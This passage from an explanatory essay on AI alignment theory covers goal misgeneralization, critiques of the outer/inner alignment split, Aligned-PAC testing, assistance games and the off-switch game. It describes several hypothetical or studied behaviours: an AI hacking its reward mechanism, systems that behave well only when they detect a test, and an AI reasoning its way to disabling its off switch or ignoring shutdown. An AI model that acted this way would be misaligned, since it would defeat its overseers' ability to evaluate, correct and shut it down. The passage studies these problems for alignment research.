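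These experiments are better evidence about objective robustness than about inner alignment. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as behaviour in which the agent scores badly but its actions fit the pursuit of some goal better than they fit an undirected policy. This behavioural definition doesn't require a mesa-optimizer, and an earlier version of their paper called the problem "objective robustness failure". *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin, which would mean the agent isn't choosing the far wall over the coin.

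It is debatable whether this counts as an inner failure. John Wentworth argues in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* that if training succeeds in optimizing its objective, any failure to generalize from training to deployment is an outer failure. If the objective is the reward in the training levels, running right maximizes it perfectly, so the researchers chose the wrong objective. The same behavior would be an inner failure if the objective were to get the coin in all possible levels, because then the researchers chose the right objective and the agent learned something else.

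Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved a result about how rare the telling levels can be before training may miss them. They compare a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is telling if perfect pursuit of the proxy can cost more than C in true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let α be the share of telling levels in training and β their share in deployment, with all other levels giving no reason to prefer the true goal. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible average reward, and ε is the shortfall it tolerates. If α ≤ ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and earns a true reward V there with

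$$V_{\text{best}} - V > \beta C.$$

Suppose telling levels make up 1% of training and 90% of deployment, training tolerates a shortfall of 0.01, and C is 0.5. A policy can then pass training and lose more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem does not show that this is likely.

The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, and training tries to shrink that shortfall. A policy within ε of the best by this criterion falls at most ε short of the best achievable reward on any mix of the levels. In experiments on small grid worlds, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralized less often than agents trained the standard way, though they sometimes still failed. The proof assumes that developers can train on the levels that expose misgeneralization and that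 the reward is correct there. Getting the reward right in rare and unfamiliar situations is an outer alignment problem, so this protection against an inner alignment failure depends on a demanding form of outer alignment.

### Turner's objection

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that outer and inner alignment may each be harder than the original problem. This can be true even if solving both would solve alignment. In that case, alignment is no harder than the two parts together, but the parts could still be much harder than alignment. Similarly, someone who can open every lock can get through their own front door, but learning to open every lock is much harder than opening that one door.

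Turner's criticism of outer alignment starts with a developer who wants an AI to make diamonds and trains it to care about an expert's evaluation of its plans. If the training works, the AI will look for whichever plan the expert would rate highest, including plans that fool the expert. The evaluation then has to withstand attack by a superintelligence, and Turner is 95% confident that any such objective would have errors to exploit.

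Turner prefers to think of reward as a chisel. Each reward changes the network slightly, and what matters is the network that results, so the reward doesn't have to match the values we want the network to have. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it treats for lifting its front paws, without wanting a dog that values lifting its paws.

The case against inner alignment draws on how people form values. Reward circuitry in the brain shapes what people value, but people don't simply come to value reward. A soldier who jumps on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to maximize reward. In this sense human values are inner alignment failures, and requiring inner alignment would rule out the only process known to have produced human values.

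In the essay, an imagined defender of the split replies that developers control rewards far better than they control the values a network learns, and that engineers built aeroplanes without flapping wings. Turner agrees that developers control rewards better but doesn't think this justifies the split. Turner treats the human case as fairly weak evidence, enough to roughly double the odds against the outer and inner approach. Turner also accepts that rewarding wins is a sensible way to train a chess program, since the rules determine who has won.

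One reader accepted the comparison with a chisel but concluded that it makes alignment harder, not easier, because developers have less control over what a network ends up valuing if rewards don't determine it. This is a good reply, since Turner calls predictable control over how an AI generalizes the main unsolved problem, and the essay offers no method for achieving it. The essay gives a reason to doubt that every safe system must be outer and inner aligned, but it doesn't show that the alternative is easier.

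Hubinger had already made part of Turner's criticism. In a passage that Turner quotes, Hubinger calls it "our biggest mistake" to have presumed that building an aligned model means finding an aligned objective and then a model that optimizes for it. Turner also reports that Hubinger now uses a looser version of the split, in which a reward for reaching gold coins only has to identify them well enough in training for the AI to end up caring about gold coins. Turner objects much less to this version, but it gives up the idea of an objective that would be safe for any system to optimize.

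### An improvement that makes things worse

Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for AI that would learn the way the brain does, describes a case where progress on inner alignment does harm. One part of the AI learns to predict how much reward a plan will bring, and the AI carries out plans with high predictions. Byrnes counts the AI as inner aligned when these predictions match the actual reward. Suppose the AI considers hacking the mechanism that issues its reward. The hack would bring an enormous reward, so an update that raises the prediction for this plan makes the prediction more accurate. The update improves inner alignment but also makes the AI more likely to hack the mechanism.

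The same thing could happen at the guesthouse. A manager who cares vaguely about doing well will try to fill rooms at a profit, but one who comes to care about exactly what determines the bonus will realize that editing the spreadsheet is easier.

Byrnes would judge an update by whether it brings the AI's estimates closer to what the designer intended, regardless of whether they match the reward better. This makes tools for reading a network's internal workings attractive, because they could connect the designer's intentions to the AI's goals without going through the reward. A commenter preferred to aim for a very good reward and accept a low risk of hacking, arguing that inner misalignment could undo all other work. But it is hard to see why the risk would be low for a capable system that can access the reward mechanism. As Turner argues, even a penalty for tampering may not deter it, since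 the rewards it could then give itself would outweigh the penalty.

Solving outer and inner alignment guarantees a good result only if both are solved completely, so partial progress on one may not help. Better inner alignment, for example, makes an AI follow its objective more closely even where the objective is wrong, and every objective that developers know how to write has flaws.

### What makes a good split

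Wentworth commented on Demski's graph that a set of subproblems can be complete without being a good way to split the problem. In a good split, each subproblem would involve only a few components of the system, ideally one. Outer alignment would depend only on the training objective, and inner alignment only on the network's architecture, its starting parameters and the training algorithm. Separate teams could then work on them without constantly interfering with each other. By this standard, Byrnes's case counts against the split between outer and inner alignment, because whether a change to the network is an improvement depends on the flaws in the reward.

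A reply under the same post defended subproblems that don't match any components, using the example of logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Scott Garrabrant, a co-author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, listed properties such a method should have. He devised systems with one property each, then systems that combined more and more of them, and finally found one with them all. None of the finished method's parts corresponds to an individual property.

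The reply conceded that a split of Wentworth's kind would be better if anyone could find one. The example shows that subproblems can be useful as practice even when nobody plans to combine their solutions. It does not support a plan in which one team solves outer alignment, another solves inner alignment and a third combines the results.

A more general objection is that any division of the whole alignment problem will separate parts that depend on each other. A training method that has to work for every possible objective can't safely ignore anything, even the number of atoms in a rock, because some objective might depend on it. Someone who writes an objective without knowing which concepts the trained system will use may choose words that the system connects to the wrong things. Simon's idea of near-decomposability partly answers this objection, because parts that interact weakly can still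 be worth separating, but the interactions in these examples don't look weak.

Critics who make this objection suggest dividing the situations instead of the system. Paul Christiano, for example, distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single mistake is disastrous, from high-stakes ones. A method for each kind of setting would cover every case, and the methods wouldn't have to fit together inside one system. Researchers could also make extra assumptions in each setting. But researchers would still have to know which kind of setting they were in, and some people doubt that running a very advanced AI could ever be low-stakes.

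### How researchers use the distinction now

Recent papers often use the distinction to classify failures. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which developers specify the wrong goal, from goal misgeneralization, which it illustrates with CoinRun. It notes that the same system can have both. Byrnes treats specification gaming and goal misgeneralization as near-synonyms for outer and inner misalignment.

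A classification needs less support than a decomposition. A doctor can distinguish infections from injuries without claiming that preventing both would keep everyone healthy.

Not everyone treats goal misgeneralization and inner misalignment as the same thing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents misgeneralization and mesa-optimization as distinct ways for a system to end up with a wrong goal, and warns that a mesa-optimizer may conceal its goal. The difference matters for testing because researchers exposed the CoinRun agents' wrong goal by moving the coin, but a system hiding its goal might fetch the coin whenever it suspected a test.

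## Treating alignment as a generalization problem

Demski's generalization-focused route requires good behaviour to carry over from training to new situations. In October 2026, the computer scientists Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua proposed a version of this idea in *Alignment via Generalization*. Developers train a system to meet some of people's requirements, then ask whether it also meets requirements that weren't used in training. The paper calls this framework Aligned-PAC learning, after PAC learning, a standard theory of learning from examples.

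### What PAC learning guarantees

A textbook draft by Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz describes Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model as the first solid answer to the question of what learning is. Suppose a program learns to recognise cows from a random sample of labelled photographs, and a loss function scores its mistakes. The program is approximately correct if its average loss on new photographs is within ε of the best that any program of the permitted kind could achieve. PAC theory gives a number of photographs that is enough to ensure this with probability 1 − δ. It can't be certain because the sample might be unrepresentative.

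The promise covers only photographs from the same source, scored by the same loss function. If every cow in the sample stood on grass, the program may have learned to look for grass, and would then miss a cow on sand. Mathematics can avoid this problem because a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people want, a valid proof, but few other tasks have such a test.

The paper's main example is a self-driving car. Nobody knows how to write "drive safely and comfortably" as a loss function, so developers might train the car to predict what human drivers do. But many people roll through stop signs, and rare hazards hardly affect an average over ordinary driving. Suppose one situation in 100,000 contains a hazard. Model A assigns equal probability to hitting it and going around it, while model B always goes around it. With the usual logarithmic loss, the mistake adds 0.69 to A's loss in that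 situation but only 0.000007 to its average loss. A can offset this by predicting slightly better how far left or right people drive on a wide road, and it will then score better than B.

### Many requirements instead of one objective

Engineers get around this by designing separate tests for separate aspects of driving, and Aligned-PAC makes that practice precise. A proxy consists of a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of situations and a threshold τ, which is the highest acceptable average loss. One proxy might measure imitation on ordinary roads, and another might measure collisions in hazardous situations only. Each proxy stands for one requirement, and a distribution T determines how likely each requirement is to come up. The goal is to find a system h that minimizes

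$$\Pr_{(\ell, D, \tau) \sim T}\left[\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(h, x)] > \tau \,\right],$$

the probability that h violates a requirement drawn at random. Once the car imitates people well enough, imitating them even better earns nothing, so it can't compensate for collisions. T can also give hazards a large weight however rarely they occur on the road.

A guesthouse owner could apply the idea by writing a long list of requirements, training the manager on half of them and checking whether the manager also meets the other half. This would expose a manager who had learned to meet only the first half.

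### Measuring the misalignment gap

To measure how well success carries over, the paper squares the amount by which a system misses each threshold. If r_t(h) is the system's average loss on requirement t, its risk over a distribution Q of requirements is

$$R(h; Q) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}\left[\max(r_t(h) - \tau_t,\ 0)^2\right].$$

The misalignment gap is the risk over all requirements minus the risk over the training requirements:

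$$G(h) = R(h; T) - R(h; T_{\text{train}}).$$

A large positive gap means that the system does much worse in general than in training. A small gap doesn't show that the system does well unless the training risk is also small. For example, a car that violates every requirement equally badly in training and outside it has a gap of zero.

The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements, test the system on k fresh examples of each and average the squared violations. The tester does the same for N random draws from the training requirements and subtracts. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, if losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ when

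$$k \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon} \quad \text{and} \quad N \ge \frac{8}{\epsilon^2} \ln \frac{4}{\delta}.$$

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this means 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. The two estimates together use 70,120 examples. These numbers are the same for a tiny program and the largest language model, because the system is fixed before the test begins. If developers use the result to improve the system, they generally need fresh requirements for the next test.

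Because the violations are squared, an error of 0.1 can allow large violations. A car could meet every training requirement but miss the threshold of every requirement outside training by 0.3, running 35% of stop signs, for example, when the limit is 5%. Its gap would be only 0.09, too small to distinguish reliably from zero with this test. Cutting the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

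The number of examples needed rises so steeply partly because small samples make violations look worse than they are. An unlucky sample counts as a violation, but a lucky one doesn't offset it, and testing more requirements doesn't remove this bias. The paper's multilevel estimator tests most requirements on very few examples, sometimes only one, and uses a few larger samples to estimate the correction. For one requirement, it might score eight examples together, then score each half separately and subtract the average of the two half scores. The random errors largely cancel in the subtraction, so relatively few corrections are enough. The number of examples then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and the paper proves that no method can improve on that rate in general. But the constants in the proof are large, so at an error of 0.1 this method needs about 4 million examples, and it needs fewer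 than the simple method only for errors below about 0.0015.

A pass-or-fail test needs far fewer examples. The tester draws 60 requirements, tries 35 examples of each, and accepts the system only if it passes all 2,100. A system that misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. The test can, however, reject a good system that is close to a threshold.

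### Training on many requirements

The paper also gives a training method called proxy-boosting. Developers train a model with equal weight on every training requirement, test it on fresh examples, raise the weights of the requirements it does worst on, and train again. After many rounds, they keep all the models and pick one at random for each use. With high probability, this mixture meets every training requirement on average, although individual models may fail a requirement badly if the others do well enough on it.

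This is a reduction in the strict sense, because it converts solutions to ordinary weighted training problems into a solution for many requirements at once. It assumes that a single model could meet essentially all the requirements with some margin, and that training comes close to the best possible model for every set of weights. The conversion also requires training many models. With 1,000 requirements, a failure probability of 0.05 and a margin of 0.1 after allowing for imperfect training, the theorem's guarantee requires about 32,000 rounds, each of which trains a model.

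Proxy-boosting does not address requirements outside training. The framework's central question is how many training requirements a system must meet before it will probably meet the rest, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave it open. They note that an elementary bound exists when the number of possible systems is finite and their losses can be measured exactly. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters and an error of 0.1, the standard version of that bound is about 550 billion requirements. Real networks often generalize far better than such bounds suggest, but no theorem yet establishes how much better they would do here.

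*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a class of possible reward functions and sets of prompts with two candidate answers each. For some of these sets, every way of marking one answer per prompt as right fits some reward function in the class, so learning the right answer to some prompts doesn't settle the others. The paper proves that, in its setting, learning is possible exactly when there is a limit to how large such a set can be.

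Aligned-PAC therefore reduces alignment to generalization only loosely. It restates the problem and provides good tools for checking a finished system, but it doesn't establish how to get from meeting the training requirements to meeting unseen ones.

### Where the requirements come from

Every guarantee in the paper is relative to T, which someone has to choose. If the guesthouse owner writes a thousand requirements about guests and none about the boiler, the half kept back for checking won't cover the boiler either, so a manager could pass both halves and still let the building burn down. The weights matter too, since a hundred near-copies of one requirement can together outweigh a more important one.

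Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones by studying how candidate systems fail. They acknowledge that the agent and the system might share blind spots. The theorems also wouldn't cover an agent that adapts its requirements to the system, because they assume that requirements are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Much of the problem of finding the right objective thus becomes the problem of finding the right distribution of requirements. This may be easier, because people can usually list specific requirements more readily than they can write one formula for everything they want.

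An earlier formulation, in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020), relied on a single judge. It defined an "alignment verifier" as a function that determines whether a sequence of world states is in line with human interests, and assumed that a person could play this role for a simulated world. If the person approves all 300 randomly sampled sequences, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of the sequences the system produces are bad. The paper set aside harms that arise only as side effects after deployment, arguing that all technology has them, and focused on systems that change the world while pursuing their reward.

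The weak point was the person judging the simulation. A chatbot rewarded for making people happy might gradually make them less intelligent, and the judge would see nothing wrong if the simulation didn't track intelligence. The 2020 paper called this "the matrix problem", after the film. Replacing the judge with thousands of requirements helps with harms that at least one requirement measures, but the chatbot would still pass if none measured intelligence.

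### Rare catastrophes

The pass-or-fail test described above can accept a system that violates up to a tenth of the requirements, and that tenth might include all the catastrophic ones. Developers could instead test separately for each catastrophe they have thought of, but then they would no longer rely on generalization to catch the ones they haven't.

Testing for a named catastrophe is also hard. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimated that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours and that the public would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety statistically would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. They called arguments that a car will generalize from test scenarios to similar ones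 "weak at best", and proposed formal rules of careful driving that a car could provably follow. Aligned-PAC partly addresses their objection, because testing on randomly drawn scenarios justifies conclusions about others from the same distribution, but it doesn't reduce the number of miles needed.

Rare events are an even bigger problem for proxy-boosting. Losses can't be negative, so a model can have a margin of 0.1 only if every requirement allows an average loss of at least 0.1. If one requirement allows a single fatal accident in a million trips, the margin is at most a millionth, and the theorem requires more than 300 trillion rounds of training. These guarantees are better suited to Christiano's low-stakes settings.

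Forecasting may help with some rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even if that probability was tiny. The highest probabilities grew in a regular way as the number of queries increased, so the researchers could extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and it can't forecast a danger if the test shows no sign of it. ARC hopes to analyse a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe, using methods that do at least as well as sampling.

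### Systems that recognise tests

The theorems in *Alignment via Generalization* assume only that the test examples come from the distributions that matter, not that the system is honest. A system that behaves well whenever it detects a test can violate that assumption, because real use then contains situations unlike any in the test. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if two systems behave identically in every evaluated situation and differently elsewhere, no test of behaviour in the evaluated situations can tell them apart. The result follows almost immediately from its assumptions, so its importance depends on whether real systems meet them. In one illustration, an agent takes a shortcut through lava when the blue guardrails beside it are missing, but it passes every test because every test layout includes the guardrails.

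The problem resembles an old philosophical puzzle about emeralds. Call an emerald "grue" if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Before that date, every emerald examined supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose that learners should prefer rules that depend on as few features as possible. This favours "green", because "grue" also depends on the date. "Behave well" likewise depends on fewer features than "behave well in tests", but training may not favour the simpler rule if recognising tests earns reward. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that a bias towards simplicity helps alignment less than it helps capability, and that overfitting isn't the main obstacle to alignment generalising.

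More realistic tests would help directly. Santos-Grueiro also shows that the probability of any action can differ between testing and deployment by at most

$$\sqrt{2\, I(Z; R)},$$

where I(Z; R) is the information that the system's observations Z carry about R, whether it is being tested or deployed. If both are equally likely, certainty corresponds to an I of about 0.69. Keeping the difference below ten percentage points requires an I of at most 0.005, so the observations may reveal less than 1% of what the system would need to know for certain.

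Current models seem far from that. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that every model it studied distinguished evaluation from deployment in at least some of its internal layers. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

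The wider evidence on that question is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which models that said they were being tested often behaved more safely. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which saying so made little difference, but also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that suspicion doesn't always make a test unrepresentative. If the tasks themselves make a model suspicious and it meets the same tasks in deployment, it will be suspicious there too, so the test remains a fair sample.

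Some situations are too dangerous to sample. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs". A test that offered a real opportunity to go rogue would risk the catastrophe it was meant to rule out, and the AI might recognize a safe imitation as a test. Good behaviour on dangerous inputs therefore has to generalize from safe ones, and independent sampling can't guarantee that it will.

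## From learning human preferences to accepting correction

With Aligned-PAC, someone must write down the requirements in advance. Developers could instead have the AI learn what people want. Some researchers have hoped that this would also make the AI corrigible, because an AI that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them correct it.

### Reward learning and assistance games

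A reward-learning system first uses people's answers, demonstrations or corrections to estimate a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much people want them. It then acts to get the highest expected score. In active reward learning, the system also chooses which questions to ask.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined assistance games, in which a person and an AI receive the same reward but only the person knows what determines it. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which represents the person's preferences. The AI starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches the person act.

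The person and the robot share a reward, so the person has a reason to teach the robot. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would learn only that the person prefers paperclips, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot concludes that they matter about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 from the robot's. The robot can draw this conclusion only because someone with a strong preference would have made two of the same item. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's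 whole policy.

Planning for two players with different information is usually extremely hard, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced an assistance game to a planning problem with one player. That player is an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know θ, gives the person an instruction for each possible θ, and tells the robot how to respond. Since θ is the only thing the person knows that the robot doesn't, the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. But the coordinator has many more options. With ten values of θ and ten possible actions, there are ten billion sets of instructions for the person at each step. The reduction also assumes that the two players can agree on a plan before the person learns θ.

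### When the two approaches are equivalent

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) proves that active reward learning is equivalent to a restricted kind of assistance. The paper assumes that the person follows a fixed policy, so only the AI has to choose what to do.

We can convert an active reward-learning problem into an assistance game with two phases. In the communication phase, the AI only asks questions and the person only answers them. In the action phase, the AI does the task and the person reveals nothing more. Such a two-phase game also converts back into active reward learning. The exchanges in its communication phase become the questions and answers, and its action phase becomes the task. An optimal solution to either problem gives an optimal solution to the other, so each reduces to the other in the strict sense.

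The conversion works because the AI can't learn anything more about θ once the action phase begins. From then on, it does best by maximizing the average of the rewards it considers possible. It therefore loses nothing by finishing its estimate before it starts to act.

General assistance games have no such division, which allows three further kinds of behaviour that Rohin Shah described on the podcast TalkRL. First, the AI can make plans that depend on answers it doesn't have yet. Suppose a robot has to bake a pie for Alice but doesn't know which filling she wants, and she is at the office. The crust is the same for every filling, so the robot can make it, ask Alice when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A reward-learning system would have to ask before it started baking.

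The AI can also limit itself to questions that matter for its plans. A household robot built only to learn its owner's reward function might ask where the owner would hide if Martians landed, because the answer is part of the owner's preferences. An assistant that doesn't expect Martians can leave that question until they appear. Finally, the AI can learn from what people do while it helps them. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can fetch the mixing bowl without asking.

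These results are about optimal agents. Shah said the paper is about whether the optimal agent would be what people want, and doesn't cover how to build one. Even if an assistance game is a good specification of a helpful AI, inner alignment and generalization remain problems, because a network could behave helpfully in training without keeping track of what it doesn't know about the person.

### Guarantees for repeated games

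*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees for repeated assistance games. In each round, the person sees the current preference and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. They start with no common language, so the assistant must learn what the person's actions mean.

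The guarantee compares their total reward over T rounds with the total that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

$$\text{total reward} \ge \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) \times \text{best total} - \text{shortfall}.$$

The factor 1 − 1/e is about 63%, so if the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57 over many rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total shortfall grows as T^{3/4}, so halving the shortfall per round takes sixteen times as many rounds. If the two players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of the person's actions to assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as √T, and halving the shortfall per round takes four times as many rounds. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than 63% in general, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

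The proof uses another reduction, to a problem with diminishing returns. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are 10²⁰ pairs of policies, too many to try. But an assistant's policy is a list that pairs each action the person might take with one response, and the person picks the pair that best suits the current preference. The more good pairs the list has, the less a new one helps. Well-studied methods for problems of this kind achieve 63% of the best possible value. For the two players to learn separately, the person's policy must also change rarely enough for the assistant to keep up.

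These guarantees hold only if the person follows the prescribed algorithm and their preferences don't change in response to what the assistant does. The assistant must also see the true reward after every round. That's a reasonable assumption for an assistant that suggests songs, but much less so for one whose work people can't judge, where scalable oversight would have to provide the reward.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

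An AI that doesn't see the reward has to infer it from what people do. People make mistakes, so the AI needs a model of how their preferences lead to their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an AI can't learn this model from behaviour alone.

Let π be a person's behaviour in every possible situation and R the person's true reward function. A planner p is the method, however flawed, by which the person turns a reward function into behaviour, so π = p(R). Now define another planner p′ that does whatever p would do for the opposite reward, so that p′(X) = p(−X). Then

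$$p'(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

Someone who wants one thing and is fairly good at getting it behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and is equally bad at getting that. More observations can't show which of the two a person is, because both would act the same way in every situation. For example, a hotel guest who misses breakfast every day may want breakfast but oversleep, or may prefer to sleep.

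Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra lines of code. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. One is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do in each situation. A realistic account of human preferences and biases would probably be more complicated than this.

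In an interview with AXRP (2020), Shah described an experiment that ran into the same problem. His team tried to learn a planner and a reward together. The two reproduced the observed behaviour, but an agent that optimized the learned reward earned about zero on average, the same as with a random reward. The team had to add further information to get useful results.

An AI's assumptions about how rational people are affect what it concludes about their values. Shah told TalkRL that a robot which assumes people are roughly rational might conclude from aid budgets that Western countries care only slightly about hunger abroad. He thought this might not be what we want the robot to learn, but said it is in some sense an accurate reading of what those countries do. A robot that assumed people often fail to act on their values could reach a different conclusion from the same budgets.

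Reward learning needs a model of the person to interpret their answers, and assistance needs one to interpret everything they do, so converting one into the other doesn't remove the need for a model. The theorem still allows preferences to be learned if developers add assumptions about people, such as that they usually mean what they say. But observing more behaviour can't confirm these assumptions, so both approaches still depend on them.

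### The off-switch game

Suppose an AI does have a good model of the person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether the AI's remaining uncertainty would make it accept being switched off. In their game, the AI can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off. Being switched off is worth 0, and the AI wants whatever is best for the person.

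Suppose the AI thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the AI waits and the person always judges correctly, it gets +10 in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is worth 6 on average. The AI prefers to wait because it learns from the person's decision.

If the person judges wrongly 40% of the time, waiting loses its advantage. The person then allows only 60% of the good actions, which adds 3.6, and 40% of the bad ones, which subtracts 1.6. Waiting is therefore worth 2, the same as acting.

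| AI's confidence that the action is good | Person's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 2 | 6 |
| 60% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 0% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 10% | 9 | 8.5 |

In this example, if the AI's confidence p is at least one half and the person's error rate is ε, then

$$\text{value of waiting} - \text{value of acting} = 10\,(1 - p - \varepsilon).$$

The AI therefore gains by waiting only if the person is less likely than the AI to be wrong. If the AI is 95% confident, even a person who is right 90% of the time isn't reliable enough.

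Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that an AI never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and that it gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. But if the AI is certain of the action's value, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational. They think it is sometimes reasonable for an AI not to wait. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

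The AI in the off-switch game is not fully corrigible, because it accepts correction only while it thinks people are likely enough to be right.

### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky calls a related problem "fully updated deference". An AI that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to learn from people, but it can learn by watching and questioning them without letting them stop it. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, because even if it is still uncertain, it no longer expects people's corrections to help.

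The last row of the table shows how this happens. The AI begins 95% confident, and the person is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose the person presses the off switch. The AI treats this as evidence against the action, as it should, and its confidence falls to

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 68\%.$$

Even after the AI takes the person's opinion fully into account, the action still looks worth about 3.6 on average, compared with 0 for being switched off. The AI therefore has a reason to disable the switch beforehand.

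If the AI's beliefs are accurate, it is right to expect a better result from acting. But its 95% confidence may come from a mistake in its starting assumptions about θ or about people. An off switch is most useful when the AI has made such a mistake, but the same mistake can also remove its reason to leave the switch alone. Learning more doesn't necessarily fix this, because the AI interprets new evidence using the same faulty assumptions.

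### What happens when the reward has an error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of such a mistake. An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

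The faulty AI doesn't know θ either, but it has no doubt about the part of its goal that is wrong. It thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54, both better than 1, so nothing the person says about θ can change its choice. When θ is 1, which happens in 5% of all games, the result is −50. These cases lower the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can hope to gain from the other games. An off switch that the AI can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to lose by obeying it.

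Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem is valid, but it assumes the AI has correct beliefs about θ, and a sign error violates this assumption. Carey notes that errors in the AI's starting probabilities cause the same problem.

Carey then tried several repairs. If the programmers hard-code the AI to obey a shutdown order, the person can ask for the safe action and then order a shutdown whenever the AI chooses the risky one. The result is 1 when the AI works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the AI can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty version will do so, and the expected result is negative again. A large reward for shutting down gives even a working AI a reason to shut itself down, so it never does anything useful. Another repair rewards the AI as much for shutting down as it would expect to get by continuing. This works if avoiding the switch leaves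 the AI slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the AI slightly better off, for example because the AI can reuse the switch's parts.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on as little as possible, ideally one small module that people have verified. A guarantee that holds only if the whole reward function and all the starting probabilities are right is likely to fail when an off switch is needed.

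### Replies to the objection

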